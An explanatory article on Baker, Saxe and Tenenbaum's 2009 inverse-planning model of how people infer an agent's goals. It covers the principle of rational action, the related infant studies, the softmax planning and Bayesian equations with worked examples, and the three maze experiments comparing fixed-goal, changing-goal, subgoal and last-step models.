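# "Action understanding as inverse planning" (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009)

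## The problem of inferring goals, and the principle of rational action

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states such as goals and beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Action understanding as inverse planning* in the journal *Cognition* in 2009. The paper gives a mathematical account of one part of this ability, inferring a person's goal from their actions. It proposes that observers have a rough model of how people plan actions to reach a goal, and run it in reverse to work out the goal from the actions, a process called inverse planning. They expressed this idea in equations and compared the results with the judgments of people who had watched dots move through simple mazes.

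"Action understanding as inverse planning" opens with the example of a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. An onlooker might decide that she is taking an erratic path to her destination, or that she has changed her mind about where to go. Or perhaps she has just finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and is now heading somewhere else. All three explanations fit what the onlooker saw.

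Inferring someone's goal from their actions is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not settle the answer. As Baker and colleagues point out, infinitely many goals can explain any stretch of behaviour, and a complicated enough goal will fit it better than a simple one. Suppose someone walks home from work with a few small detours. The goal of going home explains most of the route, while the goal of going home by way of the market, the post office and a particular lamp post explains all of it but is almost certainly wrong. The observer therefore needs some idea beforehand of which goals are plausible and how a person with a given goal would behave.

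Vision has the same difficulty. Graphics software computes a picture from a scene's objects and lights. The eye starts from the picture, and many scenes could have produced it, since a small object nearby and a large one far off can cast the same image. Vision has therefore been called "inverse graphics", and the phrase "inverse planning" is modelled on that. Economists, computer scientists and neuroscientists already had good mathematics for how an agent should choose a sequence of actions, which a theory of goal inference can invert. Inferring goals is harder than planning, because the observer may have to search a very large space of possible mental states.

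### The principle of rational action

This account links goals to actions through the expectation that agents take efficient means to their goals, given their situation. The article calls this the principle of rational action, or the principle of rationality. Baker and colleagues took it from philosophy and, in a simpler form, from research on infants.

Daniel Dennett gave the philosophical version of this principle in *True Believers* (1981), which asks how we predict what things will do. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, or more easily by assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do. Often neither method is practical, and then we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have.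 We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as circumstances require.

The principle of rational action lets an observer predict actions from beliefs and desires. Inverse planning, loosely described, works backwards from actions to the beliefs and desires behind them. The principle concerns what observers expect, which is easy to confuse with how people behave. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, the doctoral thesis that came out of this work, Baker (2012) stressed that the theory can hold even if people don't act rationally in all circumstances. They need only expect one another to be roughly rational, and explain behaviour by finding the mental states that make it look most sensible.

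In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely stated the principle without mental states, in terms of an action, a goal state and the constraints of physical reality. A goal explains an action if, and only if, the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal within those constraints. They used the example of the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken. They called explaining actions by their outcomes alone the teleological stance, and argued that infants start with it and begin to attribute beliefs and desires later.

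The evidence came from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), which tested one-year-olds using habituation. In this method, an experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly, then changes something and measures how long the infant looks. Longer looking counts as a sign that the event went against the infant's expectations. Csibra, who co-wrote the study, later described the films in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). A ball approached a second ball by jumping over an obstacle between them. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the ball made the same jump in one test film and went straight across in the other. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had simply grown used to a movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new.

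A control condition rules out the possibility that infants simply find pointless jumps interesting. These infants first saw the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, where it blocked nothing. Because the jump had never been an efficient way to get anywhere, the infants had no reason to infer that its goal was to reach the second ball, and they did not single out the jump in the test. Csibra reports the main effect at nine months as well as at twelve.

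Gergely and his co-authors used "intentional stance" in their 1995 title. The teleological label came later, with the argument that goals and obstacles are enough to account for the results. That argument favors the teleological account for its simplicity, but Csibra and Gergely concede that they cannot show that the infants attributed no mental states.

Later films from the same group come closer to the evidence inverse planning needs, because the infant has to infer something it never sees. In one, a small ball slipped through a narrow gap and a big ball followed by going round, but never caught up. In a further scene the small ball stopped, and twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball went past it than if it stopped alongside. In another film a screen hid the ground under the jump, and infants looked longer if removing the screen revealed empty space than if it revealed an obstacle.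 One-year-olds can apparently infer any one of the action, the goal and the surroundings from the other two.

One well-known result in this line of research is disputed. Gergely and two colleagues reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds tend to copy an adult who lights a lamp with her forehead when her hands are free, but mostly do not copy her when her hands are busy holding a blanket, as if they understood why she had needed her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and got the opposite pattern, which they attributed to distraction. The jumping-ball result does not rest on imitation, though, and there are similar findings. The review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* cites several looking-time and eye-tracking studies which suggest that infants of seven to twelve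 months may not see a goal in an action at all if it is inefficient.

### Three diagrams, and the one with equations

Baker and colleagues drew three diagrams of how an observer might think actions are caused. The first shows belief-desire psychology as philosophers and psychologists had long described it, with belief and desire together producing action. The second, a simplified diagram, is Gergely and Csibra's. It leaves out belief and shows the environment and the goal producing the action. The third, more general diagram restores belief and shows where it comes from. An agent's beliefs depend on its environment, its perceptual access to that environment (roughly, what it is in a position to see) and its general knowledge of the world. Its goal depends on general preferences that it carries from one situation to the next.

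The 2009 article gives equations only for the simplified diagram, which is the special case of the general one in which the agent sees everything relevant. The agent's beliefs then match the environment, so there is no need to track them separately. Csibra and Gergely compared doing so to treating every real number as a complex number whose imaginary part is zero, which is possible but pointless for most purposes.

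An observer who reasons only from the environment and the goal can mispredict what someone with a false belief will do. In the best-known test of false belief, which Baker recounts in the thesis, Sally leaves a marble in a box and goes outside, and Anne moves it to a basket. Sally will look in the box, but such an observer would predict the basket, as three-year-olds overwhelmingly did in the original study.

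The restriction also seems to have affected the example of the woman in the street. In the 2005 conference paper *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, where she first appeared, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe suggested that she might have realised she was going the wrong way, changed her mind, remembered something she had left behind, or seen someone she wanted to avoid. Most of these explanations depend on what she has just noticed or learned, which a model without beliefs cannot represent. The 2009 article instead lists erratic movement, a changed goal and a finished errand, all of which its models can represent, and models that include beliefs came later.

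### Planning and Bayes' rule in words

To make the simplified diagram quantitative, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the standard formal description of planning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, what each action does, and the reward or penalty it brings. In one of their examples, golf, the state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. Its effect is uncertain, especially for difficult shots, and every stroke carries a penalty of one. In a maze, which is simpler, the state is the location of the agent, the walls and the possible goals, and each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal.

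A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) define a rational agent as one that follows an optimal policy, which does best over the long run. But the agents in their models follow a policy that makes better actions more likely while still allowing worse ones. If the agents could take only optimal actions, a single step that was wrong for a goal would permanently rule out that goal.

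Inferring a goal from an action takes Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a colleague leaves her desk at noon for either the canteen or the car park. Before she takes a step, an observer gives the canteen an 80% chance and the car park 20%. Those figures are the prior. She then turns left, which is the long way round to the canteen. The likelihood is how probable that turn would be under each goal, say 10% if she wants the canteen and 90% if she wants the car park. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.08 for the canteen and 0.18 for the car park. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives the posterior, about 31% for the canteen and 69% for the car park. The car park is now the more likely goal, but the canteen is still possible.

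The planning model supplies the likelihood. An observer who knows the floor plan can work out which way an efficient person would go, without having watched hundreds of colleagues turn left. If the canteen moves, the observer can repeat the calculation for the new location. The prior gives the lamp post a low probability as a goal.

### What earlier programs could do

Computer scientists had been writing programs that guess plans, a task called plan recognition, since the 1970s. The early programs used logic to check whether the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient for reaching a particular goal. Baker faults them for being unable to handle uncertainty. Later probabilistic programs could rate one plan as likelier than another, but they relied on the programmer or a large record of past behaviour for the link between goals and actions. Because they contained no planner, they had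 little basis for inferring goals when the environment changed, such as when a wall was added.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a rational agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of recovering an agent's reward function, meaning whatever it is trying to maximise, from behaviour assumed to be optimal. The problem is ill-posed because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. Their remedy was to prefer the reward function that most separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. That may be all an engineer needs, but a psychologist would also want to know which goals people consider in the first place, which the remedy doesn't address.

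The most similar earlier work is Verma and Rao's *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (2005), from the University of Washington. They built a program that tracks a "teacher" moving through a seven-by-seven-square maze with three possible goals. The program receives only noisy reports of the teacher's position. In one demonstration, the teacher made a detour and stopped short of the goal, but the program still identified the most likely goal, and its imitator went there without the detour. Verma and Rao noted that their model could cover agents that switch goals, but they did not pursue this, and they collected no human data.

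In their review of models built on rationality, Baker and colleagues identify two gaps. Nobody had compared the models with human judgments, and nobody had explored the structured goals, such as goals that change or include subgoals, that an account of human reasoning might need. On the first gap, they are careful to say that they test only principles inspired by the older programs, not the programs themselves.

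### From Rao's laboratory to the 2009 article

As an undergraduate, Baker worked in Rajesh Rao's laboratory at Washington alongside two doctoral students, Aaron Shon and David Grimes. Baker then went to MIT to model theory of mind with Tenenbaum, and Saxe was involved from the first semester. Baker's thesis acknowledges Shon and Grimes's research on Bayesian imitation learning as a continuing influence.

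The 2005 paper, given at the machine-learning conference NIPS, already had the main idea. Its model, run on a version of the jumping-ball films, reproduced the infants' pattern, with a large contrast between the straight and the curved path after training with an obstacle and a small one after training without. The paper also reported a small experiment in which sixteen adults watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four different starting points. After each run, they rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the mouse kept passing through the same unmarked spot, people grew steadily more confident that it would do so again. This gradual shift mattered to the paper's argument because Gergely and Csibra had described goal inference almost as a deduction, with no room for degrees of confidence.

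The 2007 conference paper added the first quantitative tests of the framework against human goal inferences, in two experiments with mazes. Its model labels differ from those in the 2009 article. In 2007 the model with subgoals was M2 and the model with changing goals was M3, and in 2009 these labels are swapped. *Cognition* received the manuscript in October 2007 and accepted it in July 2009. The published version has a third experiment, which returns to the question in the mouse and cheese example of when people conclude that a detour was deliberate.

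## How the model plans, and how it reasons back to a goal

The 2009 article explains its models mostly in words and puts the formal details in an online supplement. Baker gives them in full in Appendix A of his thesis.

### The maze as a decision problem

The agent stands on one square of a grid and has nine actions. It can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall blocks the way. Unblocked moves always succeed.

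A straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2 (about 1.41) because it is that much longer. Staying put also costs 1, since otherwise an agent could stand still forever at no cost. Because the costs stop at the goal, the best plan is always the shortest route there. Costs enter the equations as negative numbers, −1 and −√2, so a higher total is better.

### From costs to a policy

The value of a square, V(s), is the total cost that an agent starting from square s can expect to run up before it reaches its goal:

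V(s) = expected total of C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + C(s₃, a₃) + …, starting from s₁ = s

Here C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in square s. The model does not discount future costs, so a step in the distant future counts as much as the next one.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. If the action leads to square s′, then

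Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + V(s′)

In a world where moves could go wrong, V(s′) would become an average over the squares where the agent might end up.

The agent's policy for a goal g favours actions with a higher Q without ruling out the others:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, one computes the exponential for every available action and divides each by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is called a softmax or Boltzmann policy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.

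The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If one action is better than another by one unit of cost, the agent is 7.4 times as likely to take it at β = 2, but only 1.6 times as likely at β = 0.5. At β = 0 it moves at random.

The effect of β depends on the size of the costs. *MDP planning and inverse planning*, an online notebook with a short program for a 21-by-21 maze, also sets β to 2, but each step there costs only 0.1. An extra step therefore affects its agent's choices as little as it would at β = 0.2 in Baker's mazes.

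There is a circle in these definitions. The policy depends on Q, Q depends on V, and V depends on the policy, because the agent's expected costs depend on how it will behave:

V(s) = Σₐ P(a | s, g) Q(s, a)

Value iteration resolves this circularity by starting with a guess for V and repeating the calculation until the values stop changing. For example, suppose an agent with β = 1 is one step from its goal, in a dead end where it can only step forward or stay put. If the initial guess for V is 0, both actions have a Q of −1, so V becomes −1. In the next round, staying put has a Q of −2 and stepping forward has a Q of −1, so the agent stays put with probability 0.27 and V becomes −1.27. Another round gives −1.28, and V stays there in further rounds, compared with −1 for an agent that always steps forward.

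Baker's agent allows for its own future mistakes when it plans. The notebook's agent chooses its next action noisily but plans as if it will choose perfectly from then on. In the dead end, planning this way would make the chance of staying put 0.27 instead of 0.22.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum write that value iteration converges to a unique solution, but that isn't guaranteed for this kind of averaging. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) built a small problem, with one decision and two actions, that has two solutions for a range of values of β. Their problem is not a maze, and it does not show that anything went wrong in the 2009 paper's calculations.

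### From a route back to a goal

Once the planner has produced a policy for every possible goal, Bayes' rule compares them:

P(g | path) ∝ P(path | g) × P(g)

The likelihood, P(path | g), is the product of the probabilities of the steps in the path, given goal g. The observer sees squares rather than actions, but can infer each action from the change of square because moves always succeed. The goal prior, P(g), is the same for every possible goal.

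Predicting what the agent will do next time takes one more formula:

P(new path | old paths) = Σ_g P(new path | g) × P(g | old paths)

The observer calculates how probable the new path would be under each goal, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the goals that the earlier paths support.

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two possible goals, A and B. The agent can go through the gap or around the end of the wall. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the route as a single choice and applies the softmax directly to the route costs.

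| Goal | Cost through the gap | Cost around the wall | Chance of going around, β = 2 | Chance of going around, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The agent goes around. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that its goal is A is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.02), or 0.98. At β = 0.5 the probability is only 0.70, because a noisy agent might well have gone the long way to B.

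If the gap is bricked up, then whatever its goal is, the agent has to go around. The same walk therefore gives the observer no evidence about the goal, and the probability of A stays at 0.50. It makes no difference that B is farther away than A. The inference in the first case came entirely from the agent not taking the gap, since an agent heading for B would have gone straight through it. Baker and colleagues call this a counterfactual inference.

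An observer who assumes β = 2 can use the same numbers to predict what the agent will do. Before seeing the agent act, the observer would put the chance of it going around at 0.45. After watching it go around once, and assuming that it keeps the same goal, the observer would put the chance of it going around again at 0.86.

### One choice or many

Baker's model applies the softmax at every step rather than once to whole routes, which can change the probability of each route. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share a first stretch before separating. A softmax over whole routes gives each route a probability of one third, while a softmax at each step gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. The step-by-step probabilities can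 also be different for the same routes in the opposite direction.

Ziebart and colleagues, who preferred whole routes, tested both approaches on the journeys of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, giving the models the start and end of each trip. The most likely route under the whole-route model overlapped with the driver's route for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 77% for the step-by-step model, so the choice may not matter much in practice. However, a maze contains infinitely many long, wandering routes, and if the agent is noisy enough, their combined weight can be infinite, which leaves the whole-route model's probabilities undefined.

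Another weakness of softmax, in either form, is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Pitis considers this reasonable when the options are independent, but not when some are near-duplicates. If the wall had two equally convenient gaps side by side, a softmax over routes would count them as separate options. At β = 2, the chance that an agent heading for A goes around the wall would then fall from 0.88 to 0.79, even though the second gap gives the agent no new reason to go through.

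### Goals that change

Everything so far describes M1, the model in which the agent has one fixed goal. M1 can explain a detour, or the woman who turns and runs back down the street, only as noise, which means a low β.

In M2, the agent's goal can change after any action. The agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ and draws one at random with probability γ, normally with an equal chance for each goal. The draw can produce the same goal again, so with two goals and γ = 0.25, the goal changes only one time in eight.

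The 2007 conference paper defined γ differently, as the probability that the goal actually changes. With three goals, a fresh draw at every step corresponds to γ = 2/3 in that paper and γ = 1 in the 2009 paper, so values of γ from the two papers are not directly comparable.

To follow a goal that may change, the observer updates after every step. This is the forward update:

P(gₜ | path so far) ∝ P(latest step | gₜ) × Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) × P(gₜ₋₁ | path before that step)

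The sum runs over the goals the agent might have had a moment ago. It adjusts the observer's previous beliefs slightly to allow for the possibility that the agent has changed its goal. The first term then reweights the result by how likely the latest step is under each goal.

In the earlier example, the agent went around the wall and the probability of A was 0.98. Suppose its next step is towards B, which has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is B and 0.05 if it is A. With γ = 0, which makes M2 the same as M1, the new step has to outweigh all the earlier evidence. The weight for B is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and the weight for A is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, so the probability of B rises only to 0.25. A second step of the same kind would raise it to 0.84.

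With γ = 0.25, the observer first allows for a change of goal, which raises the probability of B from 0.02 to 0.14. The step then raises it to 0.72. With γ = 1, the past is irrelevant, so both goals return to 0.50 and the step raises B to 0.94.

People also make judgments in hindsight, such as inferring someone's earlier goal from what they did next. For these, M2 adds a backward pass, which starts from the end of the path and calculates how probable the later steps were, given each goal the agent might have had at the earlier moment. The observer multiplies these probabilities by the result of the forward update for that moment, then rescales. This procedure is called the forward-backward algorithm.

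In the example, with γ = 0.25, the step towards B had a probability of 0.71 if the agent already wanted B while walking around the wall, and 0.14 if it wanted A at that point and might since have switched. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of B and A, 0.02 and 0.98, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.91 that the agent wanted A while walking around the wall. The observer concludes that the agent was probably heading for A then and is probably heading for B now.

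| γ | Goal is B now | Goal was A on the way around, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

With γ = 0 the two figures must add up to one, because the agent has the same goal throughout. Whatever the observer learns about that goal at the end of the path also applies to the beginning.

Predicting future paths is harder with M2 because the goal can change at any moment, so knowing an agent's current goal helps little in predicting its next path. Baker et al. therefore let some goals be more likely to be drawn than others, and estimate these probabilities from the agent's earlier paths. The model then predicts that an agent that has often headed for B will probably do so again.

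### Goals with stops on the way

M3 keeps the agent's plan fixed but lets it include subgoals. A goal in M3 is a list of squares that the agent must visit in order, ending with its final destination. With probability κ the agent adds a subgoal, which can be any square in the maze, and after each one it adds another with the same probability. The number of subgoals, n, therefore follows a geometric distribution:

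P(n) = (1 − κ) κⁿ

At κ = 0.5, half of all plans have no subgoal, a quarter have one and an eighth have two. At κ = 0, M3 reduces to M1. Each added subgoal lowers a particular plan's prior probability, which counts against explanations with many subgoals.

To find the probability of a path under a plan with subgoals, the model splits the path where the agent reaches each subgoal and treats each leg as a journey to a single goal. If the plan is to post a letter and then go home, the first leg ends at the letter box, and the agent should then take an efficient route home. To infer only the final destination, an observer adds up the probabilities of all the plans that end there.

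The three models lead to different explanations of an agent that walks around the wall and then turns towards B. Under M1, it wanted B all along and took a poor route. Under M2, it probably wanted A and changed its mind. Under M3, it may have wanted B all along but had something to do at the end of the wall, in which case it should make the same detour next time.

### The simple rival

H judges the goal from the agent's last movement only:

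P(g | path) ∝ P(last step | g) × P(g)

H follows earlier proposals that people classify movement by simple cues, such as how fast the distance between two objects is changing. Baker and colleagues wrote it as a special case of M2, with γ = 1. In the example, H gives goal B a probability of 0.94 after the last step, whatever path the agent took to get there.

H is a less simple alternative than it sounds, because it still uses the planner to calculate the probability of the last step. It therefore takes account of walls and shortest routes, which a rule based only on the agent's direction would ignore. Comparing H with M2 tests whether people use the earlier part of the path, but it is a much weaker test of whether they reason about planning at all.

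### Small worlds and known costs

The method solves a separate planning problem for each possible goal. This is easy with three marked goals. The grid in the first two experiments measured 17 squares by 9, so if any square could be the goal, there would be up to 153 problems, which is still manageable. Allowing one subgoal gives 153 × 153, or more than 23,000, combinations of subgoal and final goal, and allowing two gives more than 3.5 million. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues allowed M3 at most one subgoal.

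The planning problems also grow in realistic settings. In another of the article's examples, a head chef's state includes the kitchen staff, the ingredients, the burners, the ovens and the counter space. Each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a burner is free, doubles the number of states, so twenty such facts give more than a million. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledge that realistic settings would need approximate methods for both planning and inference, which later researchers developed.

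The other limitation, which even unlimited computing power would not remove, is that the models take the agent's costs as given. A mistake about these costs can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose the agent at the wall hates narrow gaps, so that going through one costs it an extra 3. Going through now costs 12 on the way to A and 11 on the way to B, and going around is the better choice for both. At β = 2, an observer who knew this and saw the agent go around would give A a probability of only 0.53, while an observer who counted only distance would still give it 0.98.

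The experimenters did not tell participants the penalty for each step, that the agent chose its actions noisily, or that its moves always succeeded. Baker and colleagues think people plausibly make these assumptions anyway, because the assumptions resemble what Dennett, Gergely and Csibra had described in words, but recommend testing them directly in future research.

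## What the three experiments found

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked them what its goal was or where it would go next. They compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models: M1 (one fixed goal), M2 (a goal that can change), M3 (subgoals) and H (the last step only).

| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
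| 1: the goal, judged as the path unfolds | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2: the goal, judged in hindsight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3: the next path, predicted from earlier ones | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

These cross-validated correlations measure how closely a model's predictions follow the human ratings on data not used to set the model's parameters. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect straight-line match. Baker describes the procedure in his thesis. In each of 10,000 runs, the researchers drew a random sample of the data, chose the parameters that fitted it best, and calculated the correlation with the remaining data. The table gives the averages over the runs. Without this precaution, M2 and M3 might have done better than M1 and H simply because they have an extra parameter.

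### Experiment 1: judging the goal as the path unfolds

The experimenters told 16 people from MIT's subject pool that they would see videos of intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The aliens could not pass through walls but could go through gaps. Every maze had a wall rising from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it, and three possible goals marked with letters. A was in the upper right corner, B in the lower right, and C in one of four other places.

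Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien reached a goal. Participants chose the most likely goal, then rated the other two against it from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The animations that paused earliest came first, so that nobody saw the rest of a path before judging its beginning. The experimenters rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one, then averaged them across participants.

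When the wall was solid, people rated A and B about equally until the alien had passed it, because the way around was essentially the shortest route to both. When there was a gap and the alien went around anyway, people rated B lower, which is the counterfactual inference from the earlier route example. If the alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B.

In the reverse case, the alien went through the gap and then turned towards A. People at first thought B was the most likely goal and A about half as likely, then switched to A. Baker and colleagues write that the judgments changed to B, which is a slip, because they then explain the switch as a change of goal from B to A.

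H does almost as well as M2 overall because most of the animations are easy. If an alien follows the shortest path to one goal, its last step points to the same goal as the rest of its path, and H uses the same planner as the other models to interpret that step. M2's lead of 0.01 is statistically significant, but on its own it is weak evidence about how people reason.

The trials with a gap in the wall distinguish between the models much better, particularly when the animation paused at step 10 or 11. At step 10, the alien's latest movement always fitted both A and B, so only the earlier part of the path could favour one of them. The next table shows the results when the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap.

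| Pause | Latest step | People's judgment | Models that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | Fits A and B | A nearly twice as likely as B | M1, M2, M3 |
| Step 11 | Still fits A and B | Still favour A | M1, M2, M3 |
| Step 11 | Clearly towards B | Switch to B | M2, H, and M3 weakly |

H misses the first two judgments because it doesn't use the earlier path. M1 misses the third because it gives old evidence as much weight as new. Only M2 matches all three well. These gap trials include all of H's conspicuous errors and most of M1's and M3's, so they are better evidence for M2 than the overall correlation is. M2's overall correlation was above 0.9 with every parameter setting the researchers tried.

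### Experiment 2: judging in hindsight

Another 16 people saw the longest version of each path from Experiment 1. A red cross then marked an earlier point on the path, and the participants rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. There were 95 combinations of path and marked point.

M1 and M3 cannot reproduce the way people's answers changed from point to point along a path in this task. Both models assume that the alien has the same final goal throughout, so once they have the whole path, they give the same answer for every point. They still reach correlations of nearly 0.6 because their answers differ between paths, and people's answers tend to approach the goal suggested by the end of the path.

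M3's failure depends partly on how the researchers scored it. They treated the alien's final destination as the model's answer, but someone walking home by way of a letter box may well be thinking of the letter box. Using the alien's next stop instead could give different answers along the path. In 2007, Baker and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for their subgoal model in what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment. It is unclear why that correlation is so much higher, but it is still far below the correlations for changing goals.

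M2 did better than H, by 0.95 to 0.91. The experimenters had left out step 10 to keep the number of trials down. H had done badly at that step in Experiment 1, so the comparison may have favoured H. But the best-fitting version of M2 was fairly close to H. Its γ was 0.65, which with three goals means the alien's goal changes on 43% of its steps, compared with 17% for the best-fitting γ in Experiment 1.

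Baker and colleagues suggest that the task may have encouraged people to infer changes of goal. Asking about an alien's goal at a particular moment hints that the goal might have changed later. Even so, hindsight did not greatly change people's judgments. The 2007 paper gives a correlation of 0.89 between the ratings in this experiment and the corresponding ratings in Experiment 1.

### Experiment 3: when a detour becomes a subgoal

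In the third experiment, 23 people predicted an alien's next path. Each maze had one visible goal. Participants watched an alien travel to it, then saw two paths that the same alien might take from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through a possible subgoal. They rated on a nine-point scale which path was more likely. They did this four times for each alien, seeing one more example path each time, with the earlier paths still on the screen.

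The experimenters varied whether the example paths were direct, whether the maze had a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was near the visible goal or far from it. They used every combination of these three factors, which gave eight conditions.

People inferred a subgoal when the alien took indirect paths, whether or not there was a wall. But if it had detoured only to get around the wall, they expected it to take the direct route next time. They were more confident of a subgoal when the detour was larger. Their confidence also grew when the alien passed through the same spot from different starting points. The psychologist Fritz Heider had called this pattern equifinality and considered it a sign of intention.

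M3 explains both effects. Suppose κ is 0.6, the best-fitting value, and any of the maze's 136 squares could be a subgoal. Before the alien moves, the odds that it has one particular subgoal rather than none are 0.6/136, or about 0.0044. If each detour is 20 times more likely when the alien has that subgoal, each path multiplies the odds by 20. They rise to 0.09 after one path, 1.8 after two and 35 after three, which are probabilities of about 8%, 64% and 97%. If the detours are so small that each is only three times more likely under the subgoal, the odds are still 0.36 after four paths.

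Halving κ would halve all these odds without changing which conditions give the strongest evidence. According to the thesis, this is why the correlation hardly depends on κ. Almost any value of κ from 0.05 to 0.95 fitted well, as long as β was not too low. The experiment therefore supports M3's account of how evidence for a subgoal builds up, but it reveals little about how often people initially expect agents to have subgoals.

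M1 always predicts the direct path, so it cannot learn from the detours. M2 and H can treat a detour as a change of goal, but they cannot learn the order in which the alien visits places. Even if M2 infers that the alien heads for the subgoal and the final goal half the time each, it cannot predict that the subgoal will come first. The researchers made M2's task easier by allowing it only those two goals, while they allowed M3 every square.

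### Why different models win

M2 fits best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen in an experiment, as well as the particular goal that explains each path. To test this, they calculated how probable the full set of animations was under each model, averaging over the possible goals and parameter values. The table gives the logarithms of these probabilities, called log marginal likelihoods. Figures closer to zero are better.

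| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| 2 | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1068.1 |
| 3 | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

This calculation uses no human judgments, yet it favors the same model as the correlations do in all three experiments. The margins are also large. If these values are natural logarithms, M2's lead of 9.7 over M3 in Experiment 1 means the animations are about 16,000 times as probable under M2 as under M3.

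The two measures give different rankings. In Experiments 1 and 2, H fits people's judgments better than M3 but explains the animations much worse. In Experiment 1, it explains them worse than even M1. This is probably because H draws a new goal at every step, and an alien that did this would rarely walk steadily in one direction. H therefore gives most of the paths a very low probability, although the last step is still a good clue to where the alien is going.

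An ideal learner would choose M2 in those experiments regardless of which model came second, so the different rankings do not refute the explanation. But the calculation uses all the animations at once, while participants had to answer the first question before seeing the rest. The tasks also differed, and a question about a past moment might lead people to think about changing goals regardless of what the animations showed. To separate the effect of the task from that of the animations, researchers would need to give people the same task with different sets of paths.

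### What the correlations leave open

The samples were small and came from one university's subject pool. The ratings were also averages, which can hide differences between people. If half the participants were certain of A and the other half of B, the average would look like one undecided person's judgment. Cross-validation does not help with either problem, because it tests the models on other ratings from the same experiment.

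The researchers also fitted the parameters separately for each experiment. M2 had a β of 2 and a γ of 0.25 in Experiment 1, but a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.65 in Experiment 2. M3 had a β of 5 in Experiment 3, which makes an action that is better by one unit of cost 148 times as likely as the alternative. Baker and colleagues offer reasonable explanations for the differences, though they thought of them after seeing the results. The paths in Experiment 3 were straighter, and the instructions for Experiment 2 said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

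H would probably have had a higher correlation than M2 in Experiment 2 if the researchers had kept the parameters from Experiment 1 instead of refitting them. Going by the correlations that Baker and colleagues published in 2007, M2's would have been only about 0.82 to 0.88. H's would have stayed at about 0.92, because its best-fitting β was 2.5 in both experiments.

Participants also learned from the instructions that the moving dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first two experiments, which goals were possible. In everyday life, an observer has to work out both. Experiment 3 did not mark the subgoals, but one of the two paths participants chose between always went through the relevant spot, which may have drawn attention to it.

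The correlations measure how closely a model's answers match the participants' answers, and the participants can be wrong. The experimenters designed the paths by picking a goal and a route, rather than recording people with real goals, so the results don't show how often the model or the participants would be right about a real person.

### A theory of other people, or one's own planning?

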